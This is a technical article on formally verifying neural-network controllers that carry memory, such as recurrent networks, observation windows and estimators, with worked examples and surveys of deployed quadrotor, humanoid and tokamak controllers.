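# Verifying neural controllers that have memory: recurrent networks, observation histories and estimators

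## What memory adds to a neural controller and to a safety proof

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a physical system, often many times a second. Engineers have built such controllers for drones, cars and legged robots. When a failure could injure people, test runs are weak evidence of safety because they cover only a few of infinitely many possible situations. Researchers in formal verification instead try to prove mathematically that the system, started anywhere in a stated range, never enters a dangerous state.

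Most methods for verifying neural controllers assume that each command depends only on the latest measurement, but many controllers also use information from earlier steps. A recurrent neural network passes a vector of numbers from one step to the next, a Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of quantities that no sensor measures, and simpler designs store the last few readings or the last decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists recurrent controllers among the field's open challenges and describes most existing methods as memoryless.

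### The feedback loop without memory

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and in a proof a mathematical model stands in for it. The plant state x(t) at step t is a list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, fixes the plant's future. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, it usually has twelve entries: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The sensors deliver an observation o(t), the policy π turns it into a command u(t), and the plant moves on:

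o(t) = c(x(t)),  u(t) = π(o(t)),  x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Here π is a feedforward network, whose output depends only on its current input. The plant and policy form a closed loop, in which each command changes the plant state and therefore the next observation and command. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) study this loop with noise added to the plant's motion and to the measurements. They assume that the noise has known bounds but unknown distributions.

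Real plants move continuously, but the controller samples the sensors at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. A proof about x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on therefore covers only the sampling instants. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object to an earlier analysis of aircraft collision avoidance because two aircraft could come too close between the instants it checked. Their method also bounds the motion between those instants.

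### Why designers want memory

Suppose a cart has to stop at a mark and its only sensor measures position. The sensor gives the same reading at the mark whether the cart is rolling left or right, so a memoryless policy issues the same command, although the two cases need pushes in opposite directions. Training cannot fix this. If the controller also stores the previous position, it can compute the velocity by dividing the difference between the two readings by the time between them.

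Partial observability means that the current observation does not determine the plant state. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the controller receives only an observation of that state. The best action can then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. That history grows without bound, so a practical controller has to compress it. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) describes the aim as a summary that approximately restores what the single observation lacks.

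The textbook reason to give a controller memory is that its sensors don't measure velocity. Memory also helps with noise, since averaging nine stored readings of a constant quantity cuts independent measurement noise to a third. If a command takes two steps to reach the motors, the plant's next movements depend on commands that have been sent but have not yet arrived. Position sensors don't measure these commands, so the controller can account for them only by storing them. Memory is also useful when a parameter of the plant, such as the weight of a payload, is unknown and can be inferred only from how the plant responds over time.

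Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, tested two of these causes together in a simulated task where a cart has to swing a hinged pole upright. They withheld all velocities from the controller, along with the pole's length, which changed between episodes. A controller with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, solved the task every time. A plain recurrent network did considerably worse, and a feedforward network failed entirely. A feedforward controller given the velocities partly solved the task, but less reliably than the LSTM, because it could not work out the pole's length. Velocity sensors would therefore have reduced the need for memory in this task but not removed it.

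Control theorists had long studied this problem as output feedback before neural networks were applied to it. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) points out that a linear controller with memory is enough for linear plants with certain standard objectives. The paper uses recurrent networks for plants that are nonlinear or uncertain and for objectives too irregular for the classical methods.

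### One form for every kind of memory

Write m(t) for everything the controller carries into step t. A controller with memory then consists of two functions and a starting value m(0):

m(t+1) = g(m(t), o(t)),  u(t) = π(m(t), o(t)).

The function g updates the memory, and π computes the command from the memory and the new observation. If m(t) is empty, the controller reduces to the memoryless policy.

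A plain recurrent network fits directly. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out its update, which in the present notation is

h(t) = σ(W₁ o(t) + W₂ h(t−1) + b),  u(t) = W₃ h(t) + d.

Here h is the hidden state, the matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and the vectors b and d are the network's weights, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as tanh or the ReLU, max(0, z). Setting m(t) = h(t−1) gives the general form, where g is the first equation and π is the first followed by the second. The LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are gated variants, which also compute factors that control how much of the old memory is kept at each step.

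The function g does not have to be trained. Wang and colleagues left the recurrent part of a network at its random initial weights and trained only the layers around it. These networks still recalled inputs over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on most of the tasks. A proof does not depend on how g was obtained, as long as g stays fixed while the controller runs.

With an observation window, a feedforward network receives the last k observations at once. The memory consists of the k−1 older observations, and g drops the oldest and adds the newest. At the first step there are no earlier observations, so *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) fills the window with copies of the first one. The window can also include past commands, since each is a function of the memory and observation at its step.

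A Kalman filter stores an estimate of the plant state. For a linear plant x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) with observation o(t) = C x(t), plus noise in both, the version with a fixed gain L reads

m(t+1) = A m(t) + B u(t) + L (o(t) − C m(t)).

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The last term corrects that prediction using the difference between the actual and expected observations. Because u(t) depends only on m(t) and o(t), so does the whole right-hand side, as the general form requires. If the gain changes over time, the filter also updates a matrix that describes the uncertainty in its estimate. If that matrix depends on past data, it is part of the memory.

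In the smallest case, the memory holds only the previous decision. Clavière and colleagues analyse a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The neural version has 45 feedforward networks, one for each pairing of a previous advisory with one of nine ranges of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory therefore determines which networks can run next. Here m(t) takes five values, and g stores the new advisory.

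*Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) distinguishes finite memory, a finite set of memory states with an update rule, from finite recall, where the strategy depends only on the last part of the history. Every strategy with finite recall has finite memory, but the converse is false. In one task from Heess and colleagues, a robot arm has to reach a target whose position appears only in the first observation of an 80-step episode. A window of ten observations no longer contains that position by the eleventh step, while a recurrent state can retain it to the end. The window does have an advantage for verification, because old inputs leave it after a known number of steps.

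### What a safety proof establishes

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t when it starts from a state in the set X₀. Everett and colleagues define it recursively, with R(0) equal to X₀ and R(t+1) equal to the set of states the closed loop can reach from R(t) in one step. The loop is safe at step t if R(t) contains no unsafe state. If the task also has a goal region, Everett and colleagues require the last reachable set to lie inside it.

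Computing R(t) exactly is rarely practical, because a neural network maps even a simple box of inputs to a complicated shape. Most methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain R(t). If this set contains no unsafe states, neither does R(t). If it does contain an unsafe state, the check is inconclusive, because that state may lie outside R(t).

A method is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system. It is complete, in the definition of Clavière and colleagues, if it reports a violation only where one exists. Over-approximation alone gives soundness without completeness. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains how verifiers of single networks achieve completeness by branch-and-bound. They split the problem into smaller cases, on which the bounds are tighter, until they have verified every case or found a real counterexample.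 The number of cases can grow very rapidly.

Every reachability proof of this kind also has a horizon, the number of steps it covers. In the collision avoidance study, the controller runs once a second and the analysis covers 20 seconds, when the encounter should be over. If a controller runs all day, a 20-step proof covers almost none of its operation.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) distinguishes two different problems that the literature calls "verification". Open-loop verification checks a network's outputs over a set of inputs, for instance whether a small amount of noise can change the label that the network gives an image. Closed-loop verification checks where a plant goes when the network controls it.

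Open-loop and closed-loop proofs are easy to confuse for recurrent networks, because an open-loop proof can also cover many steps. In the standard open-loop set-up, which Marzari and Marchesini describe, the analyst fixes a small range around each input of a given sequence and bounds the hidden state from step to step. This set-up has no plant, so the fifth observation does not depend on the first four commands. Its guarantee therefore does not carry over to the closed loop. For example, a steering policy that is at most one degree off at each step may pass a step-by-step check, but ninety uncorrected one-degree errors in the same direction turn the vehicle through a right angle.

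The closed-loop problem is also harder to scale. According to Akinwande and colleagues, verifiers for single networks can handle large networks on graphics processors, but closed-loop solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear plants of practical autonomous systems. Their definition of the closed-loop problem assumes a controller that depends only on the current plant state.

### Plant and memory as one state

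In a loop with memory, the plant state x(t) alone no longer determines x(t+1). Two runs can reach the same plant state with different memories, receive different commands and move to different next states. The recursion for reachable sets therefore no longer works if it tracks only x.

The remedy is to track both. Let z(t) = (x(t), m(t)) be the joint state and substitute the equations into one another:

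x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(m(t), c(x(t)))),  m(t+1) = g(m(t), c(x(t))).

Both right-hand sides depend only on z(t), so z(t+1) = F(z(t)) for a single function F. The loop is again memoryless, with a higher-dimensional state, and the definitions of reachable set, soundness and horizon apply unchanged. Any bounded noise enters F as an extra input.

Several fields use this step. Gu and colleagues stack the plant state and the hidden state into one vector before they prove stability. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) pairs each plant state with each memory value when both sets are finite, so the sizes of the two sets multiply. For example, a plant model with 1,000 states and a controller with five memory values give 5,000 pairs. When the memory is continuous, its dimensions are added to those of the plant state. The table uses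 a plant with twelve state variables, six of them measured.

| Memory | Numbers stored | Joint dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| Previous decision, five options | one of five values | 12, in five copies |
| Kalman filter with fixed gain | 12 | 24 |
| Window of the last 10 observations | 54 | 66 |
| Plain recurrent network or GRU, 64 units | 64 | 76 |
| LSTM, 64 units (two vectors) | 128 | 140 |

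The increase from 12 to 76 dimensions affects some verification methods more than others. Cutting every dimension in half produces 4,096 boxes for the plant alone and about 7.6 × 10²² for the joint state, so any method that divides up the whole space becomes infeasible. Methods that propagate a single set through the loop are less affected, and Everett and colleagues report an experiment on a system with 270 states, though its controller was memoryless. With a recurrent controller, 64 of the 76 dimensions pass through the network's nonlinear functions at every step and become inputs to the next, so the looseness in one step's bounds carries over to the next step.

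Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed exact reachable sets for a loop of this kind. The plant was two carts joined by springs and dampers, modeled by a recurrent network with four memory units. The controller was another recurrent network with eight. The computation reached the fifth time step, with each step lasting a tenth of a second. The example is small compared with a 64-unit controller.

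Size is only part of the difficulty, because the memory and the plant state are related and a crude set doesn't capture that relationship. Suppose a cart can be anywhere on a one-metre track and moves at most ten centimetres per step, and its controller stores the previous position. The current and previous positions then differ by at most ten centimetres, so the possible pairs fill 19 percent of the square of all combinations. The smallest box around those pairs is the entire square, so a proof that works with boxes must also show that the controller behaves well in impossible cases, such as a cart that crossed the full metre in one step.

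The starting set must also include the memory's initial values. Designers usually reset the memory to a known value, and both Gu and colleagues and Zhang and Xu assume a hidden state of zero, so the added dimensions start as a single point and spread only as different observations come in. Wang and colleagues construct a small GRU in which two different initial hidden states stay apart forever under identical inputs. For such a network, a proof that starts from zero does not cover a controller restarted with old values still in its memory.

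## Which kinds of memory deployed controllers carry

Neural controllers with memory have flown quadrotors, moved humanoid robots and heated fusion plasmas. Others have run on real hardware with no memory in the network. Most controllers of both kinds come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize a numerical reward. Training often involves additional networks that never run on the hardware. Some of these also have memory, but a safety proof concerns only the memory present when the controller runs.

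### A recurrent state of 16 numbers

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained a single policy to fly many different quadrotors without information about their weight, motor response or propellers. The network has three layers and 2,084 parameters, and its middle layer is a GRU with 16 hidden values. At each step it receives 22 numbers: three for position, nine for orientation (as a rotation matrix), three for velocity, three for the rate of rotation and four for its own previous motor commands. It returns four new motor commands. The policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms.

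This policy receives velocity directly, so the textbook reason for memory does not apply. It does not receive the motor speeds, which most quadrotors don't measure, or the physical properties of the particular aircraft. To test whether the hidden state contains such information, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear function from its 16 values to the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio. The function explained 95 percent of the variation in that ratio on simulated flights held out from the fit.

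A GRU's memory doesn't span a fixed number of steps, because there is no point at which an old observation drops out. Training used sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds of flight. In the experiments, the quadrotors often flew for several minutes, until the battery was empty, and Eschmann and colleagues noticed no limit on how long the policy could stay active. These flights are good evidence of robustness, but a proof would have to bound the hidden state over all possible flights.

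Two details make this controller easier to verify than it might look. First, switching the policy on resets the hidden state to zero, even in mid-air, so a proof can start from one known memory value. It would still need to cover a large set of starting plant states, since in one test the quadrotor was already moving at 4.5 metres per second. Second, the output layer computes the four stored motor commands from the 16 hidden values alone, so after the first step they add no independent dimensions. The 16 hidden values, twelve motion variables and four motor speeds give a joint state of 32 dimensions, less than half the 76 in the earlier example with a 64-unit GRU.

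The pilot's instructions also shape the memory. The policy receives position and velocity relative to a target, so a sudden jump in the target's velocity produces the same observations as an aircraft with implausibly strong motors. In a recurrent policy, the jump can push the hidden state towards values that belong to a different aircraft. A memoryless policy is unaffected because it treats each observation separately. Eschmann and colleagues therefore used moving targets in half of the training episodes. A proof for a recurrent controller of this kind has to bound the target signal as well as the sensor noise.

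Recurrent policies had run on robots before. Eschmann and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube, as a successful precedent. They also cite a 2020 four-legged robot whose policy processed sequences of readings from the robot's own body, and describe a 2025 drone-racing policy without memory that flew two quadrotors with thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11. Adapting to more than one aircraft therefore doesn't require memory, although they argue that a memoryless policy has to fly cautiously enough for the weakest aircraft it might be controlling.

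### Short windows on humanoid robots

*Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) describes a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. The policy is a three-layer feedforward network, and on the real robot its input includes a history of five steps, or a tenth of a second at 50 decisions a second. *Booster Lab* (2026) uses a policy of the same general form for another humanoid, the Booster T1. It maps a history of body-sensor readings to targets for 21 joints, also 50 times a second.

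An observation window that covers a short time can still hold many numbers. If each observation contained only the positions and velocities of 29 joints, a window of five observations would hold 290 numbers, compared with 16 in the quadrotor's GRU.

Published descriptions of humanoid controllers often name the network type without making clear whether the controller has memory. According to the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), most humanoid systems that imitate recorded motions use feedforward policies with little explicit modelling of sequences. The G1 policy above fits that description but still has a window. A transformer does not necessarily have memory, because the inputs it weighs against one another can be either past observations or different measurements from the same instant; *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) discusses both uses. *RPL* (2026) describes a transformer policy that ran at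 50 Hz on a G1 and completed six of ten traversals of a course with slopes, stairs and stepping stones, but the word "transformer" alone does not establish that this controller has memory.

*RoboDreamer* (2026) gives more direct evidence that memory matters on such a robot. Its policy, which also ran on a G1, uses Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences through a fixed-size internal state. When a test hid the current observations, the tracking error of feedforward and transformer policies rose sharply, but the Mamba policy performed much better, so it must have been relying on earlier observations.

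### Tokamak policies without memory

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) put a neural controller on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. Ten thousand times a second, the network turned magnetic measurements into voltage commands for 19 coils, which held the plasma in place and gave it the desired shape.

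The training method is actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a command. Training uses those estimates to improve the actor, and afterwards only the actor runs on the machine. In the TCV work, the critic contains a recurrent (LSTM) layer with 256 units, but the actor is feedforward, so the controller that ran on the tokamak was not recurrent.

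The critic's memory still mattered. When Degrave and colleagues replaced the recurrent critic with a feedforward one, training produced clearly worse policies. The policies were still worse when they enlarged the feedforward critic to 3.4 million parameters, almost five times the size of the recurrent one. They attribute this to the LSTM's ability to infer the plasma's hidden condition from a series of measurements and to allow for delays, a benefit that training then passes on to the actor.

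RAPTOR has the reverse arrangement, in which only the network that flies the quadrotor has a hidden state. Eschmann and colleagues first trained 1,000 policies without a hidden state, one for each simulated quadrotor, and gave them the true motor speeds. They then trained the recurrent policy to imitate all 1,000.

Degrave and colleagues kept the actor small because it had to run within 50 microseconds. That limit alone doesn't rule out recurrence, since the TCV actor has 266,280 parameters, about 128 times as many as the whole recurrent RAPTOR policy. They suggest future work could use a recurrent actor to remove small, persistent errors in some controlled quantities, but warn that it might adapt too closely to the simulator and fail on the real machine.

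Two later controllers also had no memory in the policy. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used a small feedforward actor that issued a new command every 250 microseconds on DIII-D, an American tokamak. The critic received exact values and rates of change from the simulator, while the actor received only noisy current measurements.

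*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedforward policy that receives the plasma's current vertical position and returns one coil voltage. The policy controlled the plasma in more than ten discharges, with average errors typically between one and five millimetres. The conventional controller it replaced stores more, because its update formula needs the previous command and the two previous position errors.

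Xing and colleagues also tried adding the smallest possible continuous memory, a running sum of the position error. In a simulated test on a discharge they had not used for training, this cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error from 14.1 to 3.1, compared with 6.7 for the conventional controller, all in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s². A constant mismatch between simulator and machine leaves a constant error, which a running sum accumulates until the controller corrects it.

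### A tokamak policy with memory

Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, gave a DIII-D controller a recurrent memory. The controller regulates how the plasma's rotation or electron temperature varies from centre to edge, mainly by adjusting heating power. Two plasmas with similar profiles can then develop differently, depending on the phase of the discharge and how they are confining heat.

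The memory comes from a model of the plasma instead of from the control task. Sonker and colleagues trained 25 recurrent networks on about 16,000 past discharges to predict the plasma's next state. They averaged the hidden states of these networks and trained a single GRU to reproduce the average. In the notation used earlier, with r(t) for the target,

u(t) = π(o(t), r(t), z(t−1)),  z(t) = S(o(t), u(t), z(t−1)).

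S is the GRU, z is its context vector, which starts at zero, and π is a feedforward policy. Only S and π run on the tokamak. The paper lists the GRU with two layers of 32 units, but describes a 256-value context vector that a further layer compresses to 32 values for the policy. The loop carries 64 numbers from step to step if the 256 values are only an output of the GRU, or 256 if they are its hidden state. The difference would be substantial for most verification methods.

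The controller must also store the four current actuator settings, because the policy chooses changes to them. The policy receives a leaky integral of the tracking error e as well, computed as I(t) = 0.9 I(t−1) + e(t). The weight of an old error shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below one percent after 44 steps. A verifier can bound this kind of memory easily, because an integral that starts at zero never exceeds 10E in size if no error exceeds E in size.

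Sonker and colleagues compared several forms of memory in simulation, on 43 discharges with 30 repeats each. The rotation scores, where closer to zero is better, were −383 for a feedforward policy, −375 for a policy with a ten-step window, −362 for one with its own GRU and −299 for one with the context vector. They then repeated the comparison on a second simulator, built on a transformer, to check that the policies had not just exploited quirks of the first. There the window and the policy's own GRU both did worse than no memory, and only the context vector did better. Across both simulators and both tasks, the window beat the feedforward policy in one of four comparisons, by less than the statistical uncertainty. Designers who choose a window because it is easier to verify may therefore lose performance.

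A feedforward policy that received the elapsed time scored −316 for rotation on the first simulator, better than either the window or the policy's own GRU. On the second simulator it again beat both, but did worse than the plain feedforward policy. Including elapsed time makes a proof barely harder, because its value at a given step is the same in every possible run, so it adds nothing to the spread of the reachable set.

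Sonker and colleagues ran the final controller on the real machine in only two discharges, one for rotation and one for temperature, which they present as demonstrations. The typical error was about 20 percent of the target for rotation and 52 percent for temperature. They did not run a memoryless version for comparison, so the evidence that memory helps comes only from the simulations.

### Memory outside the policy network

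A control loop can have memory even when its policy is feedforward. On TCV, the sensor signals pass through a low-pass filter, whose output depends on earlier measurements. In the EXL-50U simulations, the position reading arrives one millisecond late, which is ten control steps. The policy stores nothing, but a model of the closed loop must store the readings that have not yet reached it. On DIII-D, a conventional vertical-position controller, whose integral and derivative terms need stored values, can run alongside the neural one. Subbotin and colleagues switched off the conventional controller partway through one discharge and saw no loss of control quality.

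Estimators are another source. The RAPTOR policy never works from raw sensor data on a real aircraft: some of the quadrotors run an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems, and others run simpler filters that estimate only orientation and take velocity from external cameras. On some of the aircraft with simpler filters, Eschmann and colleagues observed slow vertical oscillations. They reproduced the effect in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Their remedy was to add a short-term velocity estimate from the accelerometer,

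v(t) = α v(t−1) + a(t) Δt,

where a is the measured acceleration without gravity, Δt the time step and α a factor below one. This adds three more numbers to the joint state. A proof about the GRU and an ideal quadrotor would have included neither the delay that caused the oscillations nor the filter that reduced them.

The table lists the six controllers whose papers give enough detail to compare. Its memory columns cover the policy and any context network or error integral that feeds it, but not stored commands, estimators or sensor filters.

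| System | Form of memory | Size | Control rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotors, Eschmann and colleagues | GRU hidden state | 16 numbers | 100 Hz in training |
| Unitree G1, *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* | Observation window | 5 steps | 50 Hz |
| DIII-D profiles, Sonker and colleagues | GRU context and leaky error integral | 64 or 256 numbers, plus the integral | 50 Hz in the training data |
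| DIII-D magnetic control, Subbotin and colleagues | None | 0 | 4 kHz |
| EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues | None, or an optional error integral | 0 or 1 number | 10 kHz in simulation |
| TCV, Degrave and colleagues | None | 0 | 10 kHz |

Three of the six controllers in this small sample are feedforward policies without memory, two have a recurrent state, and one has a window. All three memoryless policies control the magnetic fields of tokamaks, so a sample with more walking robots would probably give a different count.

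## Which hidden states a proof has to cover

A standard GRU that starts from zero keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1. The GRU in the RAPTOR quadrotor policy has 16 hidden values, so a proof that covers the whole 16-dimensional cube covers every hidden state a flight can produce. It also covers states that no flight can produce, where the policy may issue absurd commands. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of the closed loop can produce it. Whether a proof can leave out infeasible states depends on the property it has to establish. Work on recurrent controllers deals with four such properties, which are easy to confuse.

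### Four properties

Input robustness is the open-loop property and concerns the network alone. Marzari and Marchesini define its sets of hidden states from a fixed start h₀. With f for the update and O(t) for the inputs within ε of the given one at step t,

H(0) = {h₀},  H(t) = {f(h, o) : h in H(t−1), o in O(t)}.

An extra output layer produces a number that is positive exactly when the requirement holds. The network is robust if this number is positive for every hidden state in the last set. The paper's toy example is the network h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + o(t)) with inputs 1 and 2, each of which can change by up to ε = 1. The hidden state lies in [0, 2] after one step and in [1, 5] after two. The output equals the hidden state, so it is positive after the second step and the network is robust.

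Action safety concerns a single decision inside the loop. It requires that, for a given observation o, no feasible hidden state leads the policy to a bad action, such as driving into an obstacle directly ahead.

Finite-horizon safety means that none of the reachable sets R(0), R(1), …, R(T) contains an unsafe state. Unlimited-time safety means the same holds for every t ≥ 0, which is how Marzari and colleagues define safety along whole trajectories.

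Unlimited-time safety implies finite-horizon safety for every T. Action safety at every observation makes the loop safe only if the list of bad actions is complete. For a robot that moves one grid cell at a time and then stands still, forbidding moves into occupied cells is enough. A car at speed may become unable to avoid a collision several steps before it happens, so the list would also have to include the earlier actions that make the collision unavoidable, and finding them takes a separate reachability analysis. Input robustness implies none of the other three properties.

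### A loop with two variables

Take a plant with one variable x and a controller with one memory value h. At each step the controller averages its memory with the new reading and pushes against the result. Writing a prime for the next value,

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x,  u = −h′,  x′ = x + u = 0.5x − 0.5h.

The memory starts at zero and the plant starts at some x₀ between −1 and 1. The table compares the true loop with an analysis that keeps a separate interval for each variable.

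| Step | True x | True h | Interval for x | Interval for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ | 0 | [−1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | 0.5x₀ | 0.5x₀ | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5x₀ | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 3 | −0.25x₀ | 0.25x₀ | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 4 | −0.25x₀ | 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

After one step x and h are equal whatever x₀ was, so the feasible pairs form a diagonal line. After two steps x is exactly zero. The plant doesn't stay there, because the memory still holds 0.5x₀ and the next command pushes x to the other side. The swings die out all the same, since

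x′² + h′² = 0.25(x − h)² + 0.25(x + h)² = 0.5(x² + h²).

The distance of the pair (x, h) from zero therefore shrinks by a factor of √0.5, about 0.71, at every step.

The interval analysis captures none of this. At step 1 its two intervals describe a square, which includes the impossible pair x = 0.5, h = −0.5. From that pair the plant equation gives x′ = 0.5, so the interval for x cannot shrink, and the same happens at every later step. If the requirement is that |x| stays below 0.3 from step 2 on, the true loop meets it, because |x| never exceeds 0.25 over those steps, but the analysis remains inconclusive however long it runs.

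Cutting the starting range into eight pieces of width 0.25 is enough to prove the requirement. Each interval for x then has a half-width of 0.0625 from step 1 on, and its centre follows the true loop, so the largest value of |x| from step 2 on is about 0.28. But the half-width never shrinks further, so no finite number of pieces can show that x tends to zero. Zhang and Xu's exact method avoids this problem by using sets that preserve the relationship between variables.

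Which pairs of x and h can occur also depends on the assumed noise. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the line at step 1 widens into a band where x and h differ by at most 0.1, and x at step 2 lies within 0.1 of zero. The pair (0.5, −0.5) is still impossible. A proof that assumes perfect readings would wrongly exclude most of the band.

### A robust network in an unsafe loop

The same controller shows why input robustness guarantees little about the closed loop. Its memory is a weighted sum of past readings with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to less than one. If every reading changes by at most 0.01, every command changes by less than 0.01, however long the sequence is.

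Now suppose someone wires the motor backwards, so that x′ = x − u. The network is unchanged and so is its robustness guarantee, but the loop has become

x′ = 1.5x + 0.5h,  h′ = 0.5x + 0.5h.

If x starts at zero, every reading and every command is zero. If it starts at 0.01, the next readings are 0.015, 0.025 and 0.0425, and after ten steps x is about 1.8. The guarantee around the all-zero sequence is true, but it covers only readings within 0.01 of zero, and the second reading is already outside that range.

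An analyst who fixes the ranges of the readings in advance assumes part of what needs proof. Open-loop bounds become useful for the closed loop once the analyst uses a plant model to show that the readings stay inside those ranges.

### Where the memory starts, and what a reset does

All four properties depend on the initial hidden state. Zhang and Xu describe starting values other than zero as an easy extension of their method. That extension requires someone to specify which values the controller can start from, although the computation itself may well be easy to extend.

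In the two-variable loop with the motor wired correctly, a plant that starts at x = 0 with h = 0 stays there. If the controller restarts with h = 1 left over from an earlier run, its first command is −0.5 and the plant moves to −0.5. If leftover values are possible, the starting set has to include them, and x = h is then no longer guaranteed after one step.

Resetting the memory in the middle of a run can break the claim that x is zero at step 2. After step 1, x = h = 0.5x₀. If the memory is then reset to zero, x at step 2 is 0.25x₀ instead of zero. The weaker claim that |x| never exceeds 1 still holds after any number of resets, because each reset returns the loop to the original starting set, with h = 0 and x between −1 and 1.

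A T-step proof covers the T steps after a reset if the plant state at the reset lies in the starting set X₀. If resets can happen at unknown times, the analysis needs an extra transition from every reachable pair (x, h) to (x, h₀).

Resets can even extend a T-step safety proof to unlimited time. If the controller clears its memory every T steps and the plant state is guaranteed to be back in X₀ at each reset, the same proof covers every interval between resets. However, each reset also erases whatever the controller has inferred about the plant.

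### Verification over feasible hidden states

Marzari and Marchesini define action safety formally for recurrent policies. The input is a policy f, a space H of hidden states and an observation o. As before, the sign of a single output number shows whether the policy avoids the bad action. With H* for the feasible part of H,

violation ⇔ there is an h in H* with f(h, o) ≤ 0.

The difficulty lies in H*. For a loop with a known plant model, the joint reachable sets determine it:

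H*(o) = {h : (x, h) is in R(t) for some step t and some x with c(x) = o}.

In the two-variable loop, a reading of 0.4 can occur only at step 0, with h = 0, or at step 1, with h = 0.4. From step 2 on, |x| is at most 0.25. The commands for these two memory values are −0.2 and −0.4, and both push the plant back towards zero. Across the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5, a tenth of the memory values produce a push in the wrong direction, so an analyst who checked the interval would report a fault that can never occur.

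By the same formula, computing H* exactly requires the reachable sets, so an exact check of action safety still needs closed-loop analysis. With those sets, the analyst could check for unsafe states directly. An over-approximation of H* still gives a sound proof if it contains no violation. An under-approximation, such as the hidden states seen in test runs, can reveal faults but cannot prove their absence. Marzari and Marchesini instead estimate feasibility with a classifier trained on hidden states from the policy's own training runs, so their guarantees are statistical.

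Their experiments suggest how much infeasible states can distort a result. A policy with a four-value GRU had to cross a 4×4 grid, seeing only the neighbouring cells, without choosing a move into an obstacle. It violated this requirement in 23.87 percent of hidden states drawn uniformly from the whole space. When they used an exact test to exclude infeasible states, the rate fell to 1.44 percent, so most of the apparent violations could not occur. On an 8×8 grid, where they had only the learned classifier, the rate fell from 21.24 to about 13 percent, so more than half of the apparent violations remained.

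### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and Marchesini also define a quantitative version of this yes-or-no problem to measure how common violations are. The task is to compute the volume of the set of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation, and they prove that doing this exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, and an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem could be used to solve all of them efficiently.

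The argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that a formula of a certain simple form is true. Earlier work turns a formula with n variables into a feedforward network with n inputs between 0 and 1, whose output is positive exactly for inputs that correspond to satisfying assignments. Measuring the volume of those inputs amounts to counting the satisfying assignments. Marzari and Marchesini then take a recurrent policy with a horizon of one step and fix the observation. Only the hidden state h can now vary, so the policy is an ordinary feedforward network of h, and measuring its violations is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

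This proof treats every hidden state as feasible. With a known initial hidden state and a single step, only one hidden state would be feasible, and the volume would be trivial. The result therefore shows that the network's nonlinearity makes counting hard, but it doesn't directly show that finding H* is hard. This gap is easy to close. If the plant can start anywhere in the n-dimensional cube and then jumps to zero, and the controller stores its previous observation, then every point of the cube is a feasible memory at the second step, and the same reduction applies.

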